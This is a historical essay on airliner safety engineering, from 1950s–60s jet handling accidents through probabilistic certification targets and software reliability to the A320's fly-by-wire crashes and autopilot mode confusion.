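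Parts of the ground-stall problem were already known. De Havilland had considered stalls in flight and had fitted the prototype with slats (movable surfaces on the leading edge) in case a wing dropped. It removed them because they were complicated and barely changed the stalling speed. Military jets already took off with their noses high, but they had enough spare thrust to climb away from an attitude at which a heavily loaded Comet could not. Experience with them could therefore have made the practice look safer than it was. It is unclear whether de Havilland measured the effect of a 9-degree attitude before or after the Rome accident, but BOAC clearly knew that too high a nose slowed the aircraft. Everyone had underestimated how easily a trained crew could raise the nose too far at night.

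In response, British regulators required manufacturers to demonstrate that an aircraft could leave the ground from a nose-high attitude, and to find its minimum unstick speed, the lowest speed at which it can lift off and climb away safely. In November 1959 Boeing took BOAC's first 707 to Edwards Air Force Base in California for these trials, with a steel plate and wooden runners to protect its tail. If a ground stall was possible, the Air Registration Board doubled the required margin between the minimum unstick speed and the speed at which the pilot began to raise the nose, so the airline would need a longer runway or a lighter load. American rules required no equivalent demonstration, and the Board applied about 17 special conditions to American jets.

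### Dutch roll

The Board also delayed approval of the 707 because of its low-speed handling. One concern was Dutch roll, in which an aircraft swings and rolls from side to side. When the nose of a swept-wing aircraft swings to the right, the left wing meets the air more squarely than the right. The left wing gains lift, which rolls the aircraft right, and drag, which helps the fin pull the nose back to the left. If the nose swings past centre, the same thing happens in the other direction.

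When a swept-wing aircraft slips sideways, one wing produces more lift than the other, a difference that would not arise on a straight wing. In the simplest theory, a wing's lift at a given angle of attack is proportional to the cosine of its sweep relative to the oncoming air. The 707's wings are swept 35 degrees. If the aircraft slips sideways by 10 degrees, the leading wing behaves as if it were swept 25 degrees and the other as if it were swept 45. The cosines are 0.91 and 0.71, so by this rough calculation the leading wing produces about 28 per cent more lift.

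The fin and rudder must damp the motion. Grimstead writes in *Skating on Thin Air*, a memoir of flying the 707, that all early jetliners had the problem and that it grew worse at higher altitudes, heavier weights and lower speeds.

On 19 October 1959 a Boeing instructor was demonstrating Dutch roll to Braniff pilots near Seattle, in a 707 that the airline was about to receive. Boeing limited the bank to 25 degrees. The instructor exceeded the limit once, and another Boeing pilot aboard reminded him of it. The instructor then set up a roll of 40 to 60 degrees and asked the trainee captain to recover. The trainee turned the controls to the right while the aircraft was already rolling right, and it went past 90 degrees. The instructor's violent correction sent it rolling the other way. Three of the four engines tore off, and fire spread through the left wing. The crew had to shut down the remaining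 engine to keep the wings level, and the aircraft hit trees short of an open field. Four of the eight people aboard died.

According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated accidents in the United States, blamed an improper recovery from a Dutch roll beyond the company's limits. The finding is hard to dispute, since the instructor had created the emergency. But 707s had three training incidents in 1959, two of them fatal, and the triggers differed. In August, five people had died on Long Island when an American Airlines crew lost control while practising an approach with two engines at reduced power. Engineers could reasonably suspect that the 707 was too difficult for its pilots to handle at low speed.

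After the Long Island accident, the FAA ordered crews to practise such engine failures only at altitude. D. P. Davies, the Air Registration Board's chief test pilot, wanted changes to the aircraft itself. Boeing made the fin 35 inches taller, added a smaller fin under the tail, powered the rudder hydraulically through its whole range and added a second yaw damper, a device that automatically moves the rudder to oppose the swing. The lower fin also limited how far a pilot could raise the nose on take-off. The FAA approved BOAC's version in February 1960, but Britain approved it only in late April, after Davies had flown the modified aircraft. Boeing supplied free modification kits to airlines that already had 707s.

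Boeing knew about this hazard before the 707 carried passengers. It had fitted yaw dampers to its swept-wing B-47 bomber in the 1940s. Boeing's test pilot Tex Johnston noticed a marked tendency to Dutch roll on the second flight of the 707's prototype, in 1954, and recommended more work on stability. He hoped that good training would be enough, but changed his mind after the Braniff crash. The mistake was to assume that pilots new to the aircraft could manage the same exercise as an expert.

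Automatic damping later made the skill rare. According to *KC-135R 63-8877* (Albright, 2014), crews of the KC-135A, the military tanker Boeing developed from the same prototype, had to be experts in Dutch roll. Better yaw dampers then made the techniques seem obsolete, and most pilots have never experienced the motion. In 2013, a modernised KC-135 crashed after its crew encountered Dutch roll.

### Deep stall

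Airliners such as the British Aircraft Corporation's One-Eleven had two engines at the rear and a T-tail, with the tailplane on top of the fin. In normal flight, the high tailplane sits in clean air, away from the flow behind the wing, so it works well for its size. It also makes the fin more effective.

On 22 October 1963 the prototype One-Eleven left Wisley, in Surrey, on its fifty-third flight, to test how it stalled with its centre of gravity at the rear limit then allowed. The crew completed four stalls with the flaps up, then lowered the flaps for a fifth at about 16,000 feet. The aircraft did not recover. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the elevators, the hinged surfaces that should have pushed the nose down, floated fully up although the pilot was pushing hard on the control column. The aircraft fell almost level at 180 feet per second and reached the ground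 in about a minute and a half. The three test pilots and four engineers aboard all died.

A stall normally corrects itself because the nose drops, which reduces the angle of attack until air flows smoothly over the wing again. On the One-Eleven, the nose's tendency to drop just past the stall was too weak to stop the angle from increasing. The wake of the stalled wing then covered the tailplane, and the wake of the engines made this worse, so the pilots could no longer push the nose down. The aircraft settled into a stable fall.

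NASA engineers measured the effect in a wind tunnel. Taylor and Ray (1965), in *A Systematic Study of the Factors Contributing to Post-Stall Longitudinal Stability*, divided the tailplane's effect on pitch into a part fixed by the aircraft's geometry and a part that changes with the airflow. The changing part is η × α_t, where η is the tailplane's efficiency and α_t is the angle at which air meets it. The slow air in the wake lowers η, and its downward motion lowers α_t. At an angle of attack of 35 degrees, a tailplane level with the wing kept about 70 per cent of its normal efficiency, while one on top of the fin kept about 30 per cent.

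An aircraft is in trim at an angle of attack where the turning force on the whole aircraft is zero, and the trim is stable if any disturbance produces a force that returns the aircraft to that angle. A plot of this force against the angle of attack showed that the T-tail model had a second stable trim point far beyond the stall, with little control left to escape from it. In this state, the aircraft falls steeply with its nose nearly level, so a pilot looking at the artificial horizon might not realise what is wrong. Moving the engines to the wings would have allowed a lower tailplane and removed the difficulty, but designers would have lost the performance benefits of the layout.

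The One-Eleven's original elevators were moved by small tabs that used the force of the passing air, which was too weak in a deep stall. *One-Eleven crashes*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, lists three remedies: fully powered elevators, a reshaped leading edge and a stick pusher. A stick pusher senses that the wing is close to stalling and moves the control column forward before the aircraft reaches an angle from which it cannot recover. Davies had stick pushers fitted to the One-Eleven and insisted on them for British-registered Boeing 727s, to protect the average airline pilot, according to his FlightGlobal obituary.

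Before the crash, researchers knew of the general hazard but lacked the data to judge a particular airliner. Most earlier work concerned an aircraft's behaviour up to the stall, but Taylor and Ray cite a previous study which pointed out that a high tailplane must eventually enter the wake and lose effectiveness. In June 1953 a test pilot had died when his prototype Gloster Javelin, a British fighter with a T-tail, entered a deep stall. Ray explains in *Effect of Large Sideslip Angles on Stability Characteristics* that NASA started a research programme in 1964 because designers had so little documented information on T-tail aircraft.

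The crew were deliberately testing how the aircraft stalled, as certification required, and they found the fault before it carried passengers, so pilot error explains little here. Such tests remained risky. In August 1964 another One-Eleven was substantially damaged during a stall test, although all four people aboard survived, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

### Upsets at high altitude

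Jets also suffered sudden dives that were hard to recover from, known as jet upsets. On 12 February 1963 a Northwest Airlines Boeing 720B, a smaller relative of the 707, crashed in the Florida Everglades while climbing around thunderstorms, killing all 43 people aboard. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1965) attributes the loss of control to violent vertical air currents combined with large control movements by the crew. A pilot who chases the airspeed or altitude readings in such air can exaggerate each change in pitch. Thunderstorms were an old danger, but a streamlined jet gains speed so fast in a dive that the crew has little time to correct it. In February 1964 an Eastern Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans, killing 58, after turbulence combined with a fault in its pitch-trim system. Airlines then taught pilots to hold a steady attitude in turbulence, let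 speed and height vary, and leave the trim alone. A Pan American 707 had already survived a long dive over the Atlantic in February 1959, but that dive began when the autopilot disconnected unnoticed, so it was a warning about recovering from dives more than about turbulence.

### Sinking with the engines at idle

The Boeing 727, which entered service in 1964, had large flaps that let it land on short runways. The flaps produced a lot of drag when fully extended, so with the engines at idle the aircraft could descend very steeply. A pilot who then added power had to wait for the engines to spin up and for the thrust to slow the descent.

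On 11 November 1965 a United Airlines 727 approached Salt Lake City too high and descended at about 2,300 feet per minute, roughly three times the normal rate. The first officer reached for the throttles to add power, but the captain stopped him. The captain later called for thrust, but too late, and the aircraft struck the ground 335 feet short of the runway. The impact broke a fuel line that ran through the fuselage to the rear engines, and 43 of the 91 people aboard died, though many more might have survived.

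US rules require a jet to be able to climb away from an abandoned landing with the thrust its engines reach eight seconds after the pilot moves the throttles from idle. An aircraft descending at 2,300 feet per minute loses about 300 feet in eight seconds.

The Civil Aeronautics Board blamed the captain for failing to slow the descent in time, and the evidence supports that finding. The aircraft was working, and the first officer had recognised the need for power. Slow engine response was also already known, since military pilots had dealt with it from the first jets of the 1940s. Airlines responded by training crews to settle into a steady descent early, with the engines well above idle, and to abandon the approach if the aircraft was sinking too fast.

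The Salt Lake City crash was one of four fatal 727 crashes in less than six months, but the other three do not clearly share its cause. Investigators never established why a United 727 descended into Lake Michigan in August 1965 or why an All Nippon Airways 727 crashed into Tokyo Bay in February 1966. They found that the crew of an American Airlines 727, which crashed at Cincinnati three days before Salt Lake City, had failed to monitor their altimeters as visibility worsened. The 727 remained in airline service for decades with the same basic wing and engine layout, which suggests that better training could manage the hazard. It does not prove that retraining ended the run of accidents, because the cluster may have been partly coincidence.

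## Estimating failures nobody had seen, 1960s to 1980s

After the early jet accidents, regulators wrote rules to prevent the failures that had caused them, such as bursting cabins and stalls on the runway. By the early 1960s, manufacturers were developing systems with no accident history, including autopilots that could land an airliner in fog. British regulators began to decide in advance how rare a dangerous failure had to be. The manufacturer then had to show, mainly by analysis, that its design would meet that figure. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982.

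Older rules for aircraft systems contained no such figures. Tye and Lloyd (1981) recall in *Is it Safe?* that regulators wrote separate requirements for each class of system and called for duplicate or standby equipment "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion". In *The Safety and Reliability of Complex Systems*, a paper from Britain's Air Registration Board, Lloyd distinguished rules that interpret past experience from rules that start with a chosen level of safety and work with probabilities. Rules based on experience suited the equipment their writers knew, but the International Federation of Airworthiness notes that people in the industry came to find them too constraining.

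### Landing in fog

The Board wanted the risk of a fatal accident during automatic landing to be less than one in ten million landings, according to Lumsden, in *Autoland Development for the VC10*. It had no accident record to work from and was slow to write detailed rules. In 1968 its requirements were still technical notes and working drafts. *Autolanding and Safety* (Mayes, 1968) attributes this to the Board's reluctance to devise arbitrary regulations for something so new. By then passengers had already flown with part of the technology. On 10 June 1965 a Hawker Siddeley Trident landing at Heathrow automatically performed the flare, the final raising of the nose before touchdown. The Board had approved the equipment a week earlier, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965).

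A rough calculation shows why designers turned to duplicate autopilots. Suppose the aircraft depends on its autopilot for the last 30 seconds of a landing, and any failure in that time is fatal. To meet the Board's target, a single autopilot would have to average about 83,000 hours between failures. If a second autopilot could always take over, and the two failed independently, each would need to average only about 26 hours.

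Elliott Brothers used two autopilots in its system for the Vickers VC10. Each had its own power supply and a monitor that disconnected it if important components disagreed. If the active autopilot failed during a landing, the other was meant to take control automatically. But the second autopilot was often not quite synchronized with the first, and the jolt as it took over made it disconnect too. Many disconnections were also false alarms. The VC10 won approval for landings in moderately poor visibility, but engineers never reduced the disconnections enough for landings in the thickest fog. British Airways gave up automatic landing on the VC10 in 1973, partly because its VC10s seldom flew to foggy airports.

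### From one in a million to one in a billion

Concorde also had complex systems and no predecessor in airline service. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces today's best-known safety target to the standards regulators wrote for Concorde in the 1960s.

The British regulators put the risk of a severe accident from all causes at about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. They estimated, very roughly, that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. For Concorde, they therefore wanted the combined risk of all catastrophic system failures to be no more than:

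10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour

Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved laborious. When the regulators carried the Concorde standards over into Britain's general rules, they simplified the task by assuming that an airliner had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control, whichever combination of faults causes it. An equal share for each gives:

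10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Accounts differ on where the 10^-7 figure came from. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts the accident rate of the 1970s at about four per million hours, a tenth of them due to systems, and presents 10^-7 as a deliberate improvement on that record. The UK government's *Regulatory Article 1230* treats 10^-7 as roughly the rate of crashes from technical causes that analysts found in past accidents. In both accounts, the one-in-a-billion figure is a rounded share of a budget rather than a measurement. It also depends on the guess of 100 conditions per aircraft. If an aircraft had 500, each exactly at the limit, their combined rate would be half the all-cause accident rate that the British regulators had started with.

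The target is less extreme than it looks when many aircraft of the same type are in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system with a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 such systems, about ten failures would be expected across the fleet. The FAA has kept its figures because systems designed under them, with other safeguards, have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not regard the figures as accident-rate goals.

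### The system safety assessment

The FAA introduced the British figures in an advisory circular, 25.1309-1, in September 1982. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with a rule, and a manufacturer may propose another. Under the rule, section 25.1309, the worse a failure's effects, the less likely it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which replaced the 1982 circular, explains that engineers had struggled to assess systems that were complex, closely connected or based on new technology. Numbers were meant to support their judgement in such cases.

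A system safety assessment ranks the effects of each failure by severity and sets how improbable it must be. The 1982 circular had three severity categories, while the 2024 version uses the same five as Europe.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10^-3 |
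| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

Engineers start by listing what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing down on the runway. They then ask what would happen if each function stopped or worked wrongly, and rate how severe the result would be. This rating relies on judgement, and it determines how much work follows. For a major failure, a comparison with similar systems already in service may be enough, but a catastrophic one needs a very thorough analysis. Rating a failure too low therefore reduces both the scrutiny it gets and the reliability required. Boeing, for example, rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the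 nose down, as only "major" in normal flight.

For the serious categories, engineers usually draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through the events that could cause it, marking whether one event is enough or several must happen together. For example, a function might have a main channel and a backup, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours on average. If the crew confirms that both are working before a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both during the flight is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or 10^-10, which is a tenth of the catastrophic limit.

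Now suppose a failed backup gives no warning and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours. On average, 500 hours have passed since the last test, so the chance that the backup has already failed is about 0.005. The risk of losing both channels becomes 10^-5 × 0.005, or 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 50 times the limit. Manufacturers use such calculations to decide how often airlines must check for hidden failures.

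If both channels also depend on one power supply that fails once every ten million hours, the supply alone adds a risk of 10^-7 per hour. This design would also break a stricter rule. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. The 1988 circular allowed rare exceptions where any knowledgeable person would agree that a failure "simply would not occur", but a clean service record, however long, could "never be enough" to prove that.

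A failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the parts, write down the ways each can fail and trace the consequences upwards. A valve might stick open, stick shut or leak. Modern microcircuits have too many elements for a complete list, so engineers often analyse the failure of whole functions instead. In other studies, engineers test the assumption that failures are independent. They look at equipment installed side by side in each part of the aircraft, and at events such as a burst tyre or a lightning strike that could damage several systems at once.

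In 1988 the FAA considered it unfeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If a warning was clear, the pilots had enough time and the task required only ordinary skill, the manufacturer could assume in its calculations that they would respond correctly, with no chance of error.

### When no rule fits

A probability target can apply to a system that no rule mentions by name, but only to systems. Section 25.1309 covers a stall-warning device, for example, but not an aircraft's natural behaviour in a stall or the strength of its structure. Special conditions fill the gaps. The legal test for writing one, as the National Academies quote it, is that existing rules lack "adequate or appropriate safety standards, because of a novel or unusual design feature".

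A special condition must provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules. With no service record to compare, equivalence is a matter of judgement. The procedure can also discourage useful changes. Some manufacturers told the National Academies that they had avoided new features because they had no accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even when the features might have made the aircraft safer overall.

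### What testing can prove

To confirm a calculated failure rate of *p* by running the system, a manufacturer would need about 3/*p* trials in a row without a failure. This is the rule of three, which gave the limit of 60 per million for Concorde's clean record. The 3 comes from the chance of *N* successes in a row, (1 − *p*)^*N* or roughly e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *pN* is about 3.

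Showing a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system running continuously, or more than 800 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day.

For electronic or mechanical parts, engineers avoid the problem by measuring each part's failure rate, which is much higher, and combining the results. This method does not work for software, because software does not wear out. Any fault is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it. Two papers in 1993 examined whether any other method could demonstrate such low failure rates for software.

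Programmers normally find a fault, fix it and test again, so the failure rate falls over time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined whether this process could make the rate low enough for life-critical software. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the removal of one bug and on 0.08 per cent after the removal of six. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reduce the chance of failure to one in a billion during a ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend continues and that no repair introduces a new fault.

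Littlewood and Strigini argued that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, should put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and would have to watch it run for a billion hours before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. Anyone who claims more after a short test is relying on earlier beliefs, perhaps about similar programs. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two programs are, and wondered whether experience with automatic landing software should count as evidence about fly-by-wire software.

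These limits do not apply to every program. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Butler and Finelli also found that if each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would in theory be enough for a program that receives one input a month. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second.

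### Software levels

Regulators dealt with the problem by checking how manufacturers developed software, without requiring a failure rate. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published DO-178A in 1985 after its committee had looked for numerical targets and found no method it could trust. The FAA accepted the standard and agreed that nobody could estimate "the number or kinds of software errors, if any, that may remain" after testing.

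The next version, DO-178B, sorted software into five levels that match the hazard categories, from level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to level E for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require a more rigorous process. At level A, developers must trace the code back to its requirements and show, among other things, that their tests exercised each condition in every decision the program makes. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe these levels as a way to control systematic errors, which are design mistakes that affect every copy. Meeting level A does not demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9.

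Littlewood and Strigini called this an "insufficient method of certification". A careful process makes errors less likely, but its past success proves little about the next product. If a development method has worked *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that still leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear regulators, for example, would not assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged designers to provide separate backup.

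Airliners still came to rely more on software. When Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, its head of avionics, Brian Perry, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software, according to *Design for Validation*.

### Failures missing from the tree

A fault tree includes only the failures that someone has put in it. Tye and Lloyd considered a methodical search the best way to avoid overlooking something in an elaborate system. But Thomas (2017), a lecturer on safety-critical systems, observes that most failure modes and effects analyses still depend on "intuition and judgement". Littlewood and Strigini write that an incomplete fault tree is one of the things that can undermine a calculation. They add that conventional reliability figures leave out design mistakes, although these appear to cause many accidents in complex systems.

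A small chance that a fault tree omits a cause of failure can raise the expected failure rate well above the calculated one. Suppose the analysis gives the target rate of 10^-9 per hour, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have missed a cause that would bring the aircraft down at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. That possibility adds 10^-3 × 10^-5, or 10^-8, to the expected rate, making it 11 times the target.

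But the calculation was never the only protection. The 1988 circular calls for a "fail-safe" design, which combines measures such as backup systems, physical separation, warnings and safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". Engineers must assume that any single part can fail, so they do not need to know why it would. A second hydraulic system on the other side can protect the aircraft against a leak, a manufacturing flaw or a cause nobody has thought of, provided the cause disables only one system.

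A safety margin works well against many mechanical and electrical failures, but it protects only against more of the kind of stress that designers allowed for. The Comet's test cabin withstood double its working pressure, yet repeated normal pressure burst cabins in service. Software usually can't be protected this way, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under excessive load.

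Redundancy has a similar weakness, since two computers running the same program will make the same mistake. To avoid this, designers can give each computer a program written by a different team and let the computers vote. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. The chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about 10^-8 if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they are not. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program handles wrongly is more likely to cause another team's program to fail.

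## Fly-by-wire and mode confusion, 1988 to 1996

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner in which digital computers controlled all the flight surfaces. Testing could not prove the software safe, so the aircraft's designers arranged the computers to catch one another's errors. Between 1988 and 1994, four A320s and an Airbus of an older design crashed. Investigators did not establish that a flight-control computer had failed in any of the five accidents. Several instead involved mode confusion, in which a crew misunderstands what the automation is doing or will do next.

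### From sidestick to control surface

In earlier Airbus models, rods, cables and pulleys carried the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators. An A320 pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers decide how far to move each control surface. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), engineers at Aerospatiale, the French company that designed the system, describe it in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*. The pilot pulls or pushes the stick to request a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 g in level flight, and moves it sideways to request a rate of roll. Sensors measure what the aircraft is doing, and the computers move the surfaces until the aircraft matches the request.

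Five main computers do this work. Two control the elevators and ailerons, and three control the elevators and the spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to reduce lift. The two kinds have different manufacturers, microprocessors and specifications, so one design fault is less likely to disable all five. Each computer has two channels running different programs, one to command the surfaces and one to check the commands. If the channels disagree by too much for too long, the computer disconnects and another takes over. The aircraft can fly safely on one computer, and if all five fail, mechanical links to the rudder and tailplane still give the pilots some control.

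The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment all followed one specification. Airbus's two kinds of computer had different specifications, which removed one source of shared mistakes.

### Control laws and envelope protection

A control law is the set of rules the computers use to translate the pilot's input. The A320 normally uses the most capable law and falls back on simpler ones when failures leave it without enough reliable data.

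| Control law | What pulling the stick does | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a load factor | The computers cap the angle of attack |
| Alternate | Requests a load factor | The pilot can override what protection remains |
| Direct | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick | Warnings only |

In normal law the computers also keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g, the nose between 15 degrees down and 30 degrees up, and the bank below about 65 degrees, and they resist excessive speed. Airbus (2005) explained in a presentation that the aircraft stays inside its normal limits when the pilot releases the stick and flies at the maximum safe limit when the pilot holds the stick on its stops.

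These limits were meant to remove several failure modes that had killed people in earlier jets, including stalls, steep spiral dives and recoveries violent enough to break the aircraft. Some jets already had a stick pusher to guard against stalls, but it worked by overriding the pilot. An A320 pilot could pull the stick fully back to avoid a mountain and get nearly all the lift the wing could produce. Airbus' *The Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft* credits this protection with reducing accidents in which crews lose control in flight. Crews still had to notice when the protection was lost, as the crew of Air France 447 failed to do in 2009 when their A330 stalled in alternate law.

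Regulators wrote special conditions for the novel features. Briere and colleagues list eleven topics that the authorities addressed on the A320 and its larger successors, including envelope protection, the sidestick, lightning and software checks. None covers whether pilots can keep track of the autopilot's modes.

### The autopilot and the flight management system

The flight controls carry out commands from either the pilot or the autopilot. When the autopilot is on, the pilot directs it by setting a height, heading, speed or rate of descent on a panel below the windscreen. The flight management system is a separate computer that stores the route and can direct the autopilot to follow it for most of the flight. Pilots program it through a keyboard.

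A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen speed. Some modes change without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Cockpit displays show the current mode as an abbreviation.

Boeing's 757 and later 737s combined this kind of automation with conventional flight controls, so mode confusion could occur without fly-by-wire. Much of the early research on it was about Boeing aircraft.

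### Habsheim

On 26 June 1988, less than three months after Air France received its first A320, one of its crews flew another A320 with 136 people aboard low over an airfield at Habsheim, in eastern France, during an air show. The captain, Michel Asseline, had planned to pass at 100 feet but flew at about 30, with the nose high and the engines at idle. He called for full power too late to clear the trees beyond the runway, and three passengers died.

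The French investigators concluded that the aircraft had been too low and too slow, and that the engines had accelerated as their certification required. Asseline maintained that the engines had responded late and that the computers had blocked his command to raise the nose. He and his supporters also alleged that someone had tampered with the flight recorders. French courts convicted Asseline of involuntary manslaughter.

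Asseline's complaint about the nose is consistent with a system that was working. The aircraft was already close to its maximum angle of attack, and in normal law the computers prevented him from exceeding it. In an older jet he could have pulled harder, but he would probably have stalled. Envelope protection can get the most from the wing, but it cannot restore speed and height that the pilot has given up. The A320 automatically added full thrust at high angles of attack, but not below 100 feet, where this would have interfered with landing. The delay while the engines spun up was the same hazard that had caught the 727 crew at Salt Lake City in 1965. Habsheim is therefore better evidence of how far a pilot could trust the new protections than of problems with modes.

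### Bangalore

An Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 people. It was in "open descent" mode, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft controls its speed by pitching up or down. This mode does not apply any height limits stored in the flight management system. It works well at high altitude but leaves very little margin near the ground.

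Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of studies for NASA, trace the crash partly to the number of ways into this mode. A pilot could enter it by selecting a lower height and pulling the altitude knob, or by pulling the speed knob if the aircraft was already in a mode for climbing or descending quickly. The aircraft also entered open descent by itself if the pilot selected a lower height while it was levelling off, within about 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods think this happened at Bangalore. A pilot who did not realise how close he was to the old target would have had no reason to expect a new mode or to look for one on the display.

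The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain enough power. The Indian inquiry could not determine why the mode had engaged, so any explanation of that is a reconstruction. The inquiry blamed the pilots for failing to add power after automatic callouts of their falling height. The A320 also gave them fewer physical cues than older aircraft, because its thrust levers stay still when the automatic thrust system changes power.

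### Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg. The crew had prepared for runway 23, but the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* recounts that they accepted runway 05 to avoid a delay, when they were already very close to the start of that approach. While lining up with the runway, the aircraft began a very steep descent and hit Mont Sainte-Odile. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an Airbus A320-111 on Mt Sainte-Odile* records that 87 of the 96 people aboard died. The captain had 162 hours on the type and the copilot had 61.

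The same knob set the descent as a flight path angle in degrees in one mode and as a vertical speed in feet per minute in the other. The display left off the last two digits of the vertical speed, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". According to the leading hypothesis, the crew meant to select an angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead.

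The rate of descent equals the speed over the ground multiplied by the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, so at an approach speed of 145 knots a 3.3-degree descent requires:

145 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute

A descent of 3,300 feet per minute is almost four times as fast and, at the same groundspeed, gives a slope of nearly 13 degrees.

The flight path fits this explanation. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, published by RVS, a computer science group at Bielefeld University, puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from a radio beacon near the airport. The aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, 9 miles from the beacon, where it should have been at 4,300 feet. A 3.3-degree descent would have lost 700 feet over those two miles. The aircraft instead lost 2,380 feet, which took only about 43 seconds at 3,300 feet per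 minute.

It is not certain how the wrong descent came about. Adenot and Nehme describe two possible slips in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*. The captain may have forgotten to change the mode before dialling 3.3, or he may have meant to use vertical speed and dialled the angle from his briefing out of habit. They add that the cockpit transcript shows the crew more concerned with heading than with height and speed. The investigators could not rule out a failure of the control panel. Even allowing for that, they believed that the "ergonomic design" of the vertical controls could have contributed, according to Aviation Safety Network.

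Two simple measures, a ground proximity warning system and a display showing vertical speed with all four digits, might have prevented the crash. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with the warning system, which had greatly reduced crashes into terrain since the 1970s. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits.

### Warsaw

At Warsaw on 14 September 1993, the crew knew what they wanted the aircraft to do, but it delayed carrying out their commands. The Lufthansa A320, with 70 people aboard, landed in heavy rain after a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in wind. The pilots had added speed as a precaution, but the wind had shifted to blow partly from behind, so they crossed the runway threshold fast. The aircraft touched down gently on its right wheels first.

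Spoilers and reverse thrust can bring down an airliner if they operate in flight. In May 1991 a thrust reverser had opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and all 223 people aboard died. The A320's logic was designed to prevent in-flight operation by blocking both systems until it detected touchdown. The reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition or when the main wheels were spinning fast enough. On a wet runway, with little weight on the left leg, neither condition was met, so both systems stayed blocked.

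An investigation source told The Independent that the brakes did not operate until nine seconds after touchdown. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 700 metres in that time. The A320 ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and burned. The pilot in the right-hand seat and a passenger overcome by smoke died. Both pilots were very experienced on the A320, according to RVS, so inexperience is a weaker explanation here than at Strasbourg.

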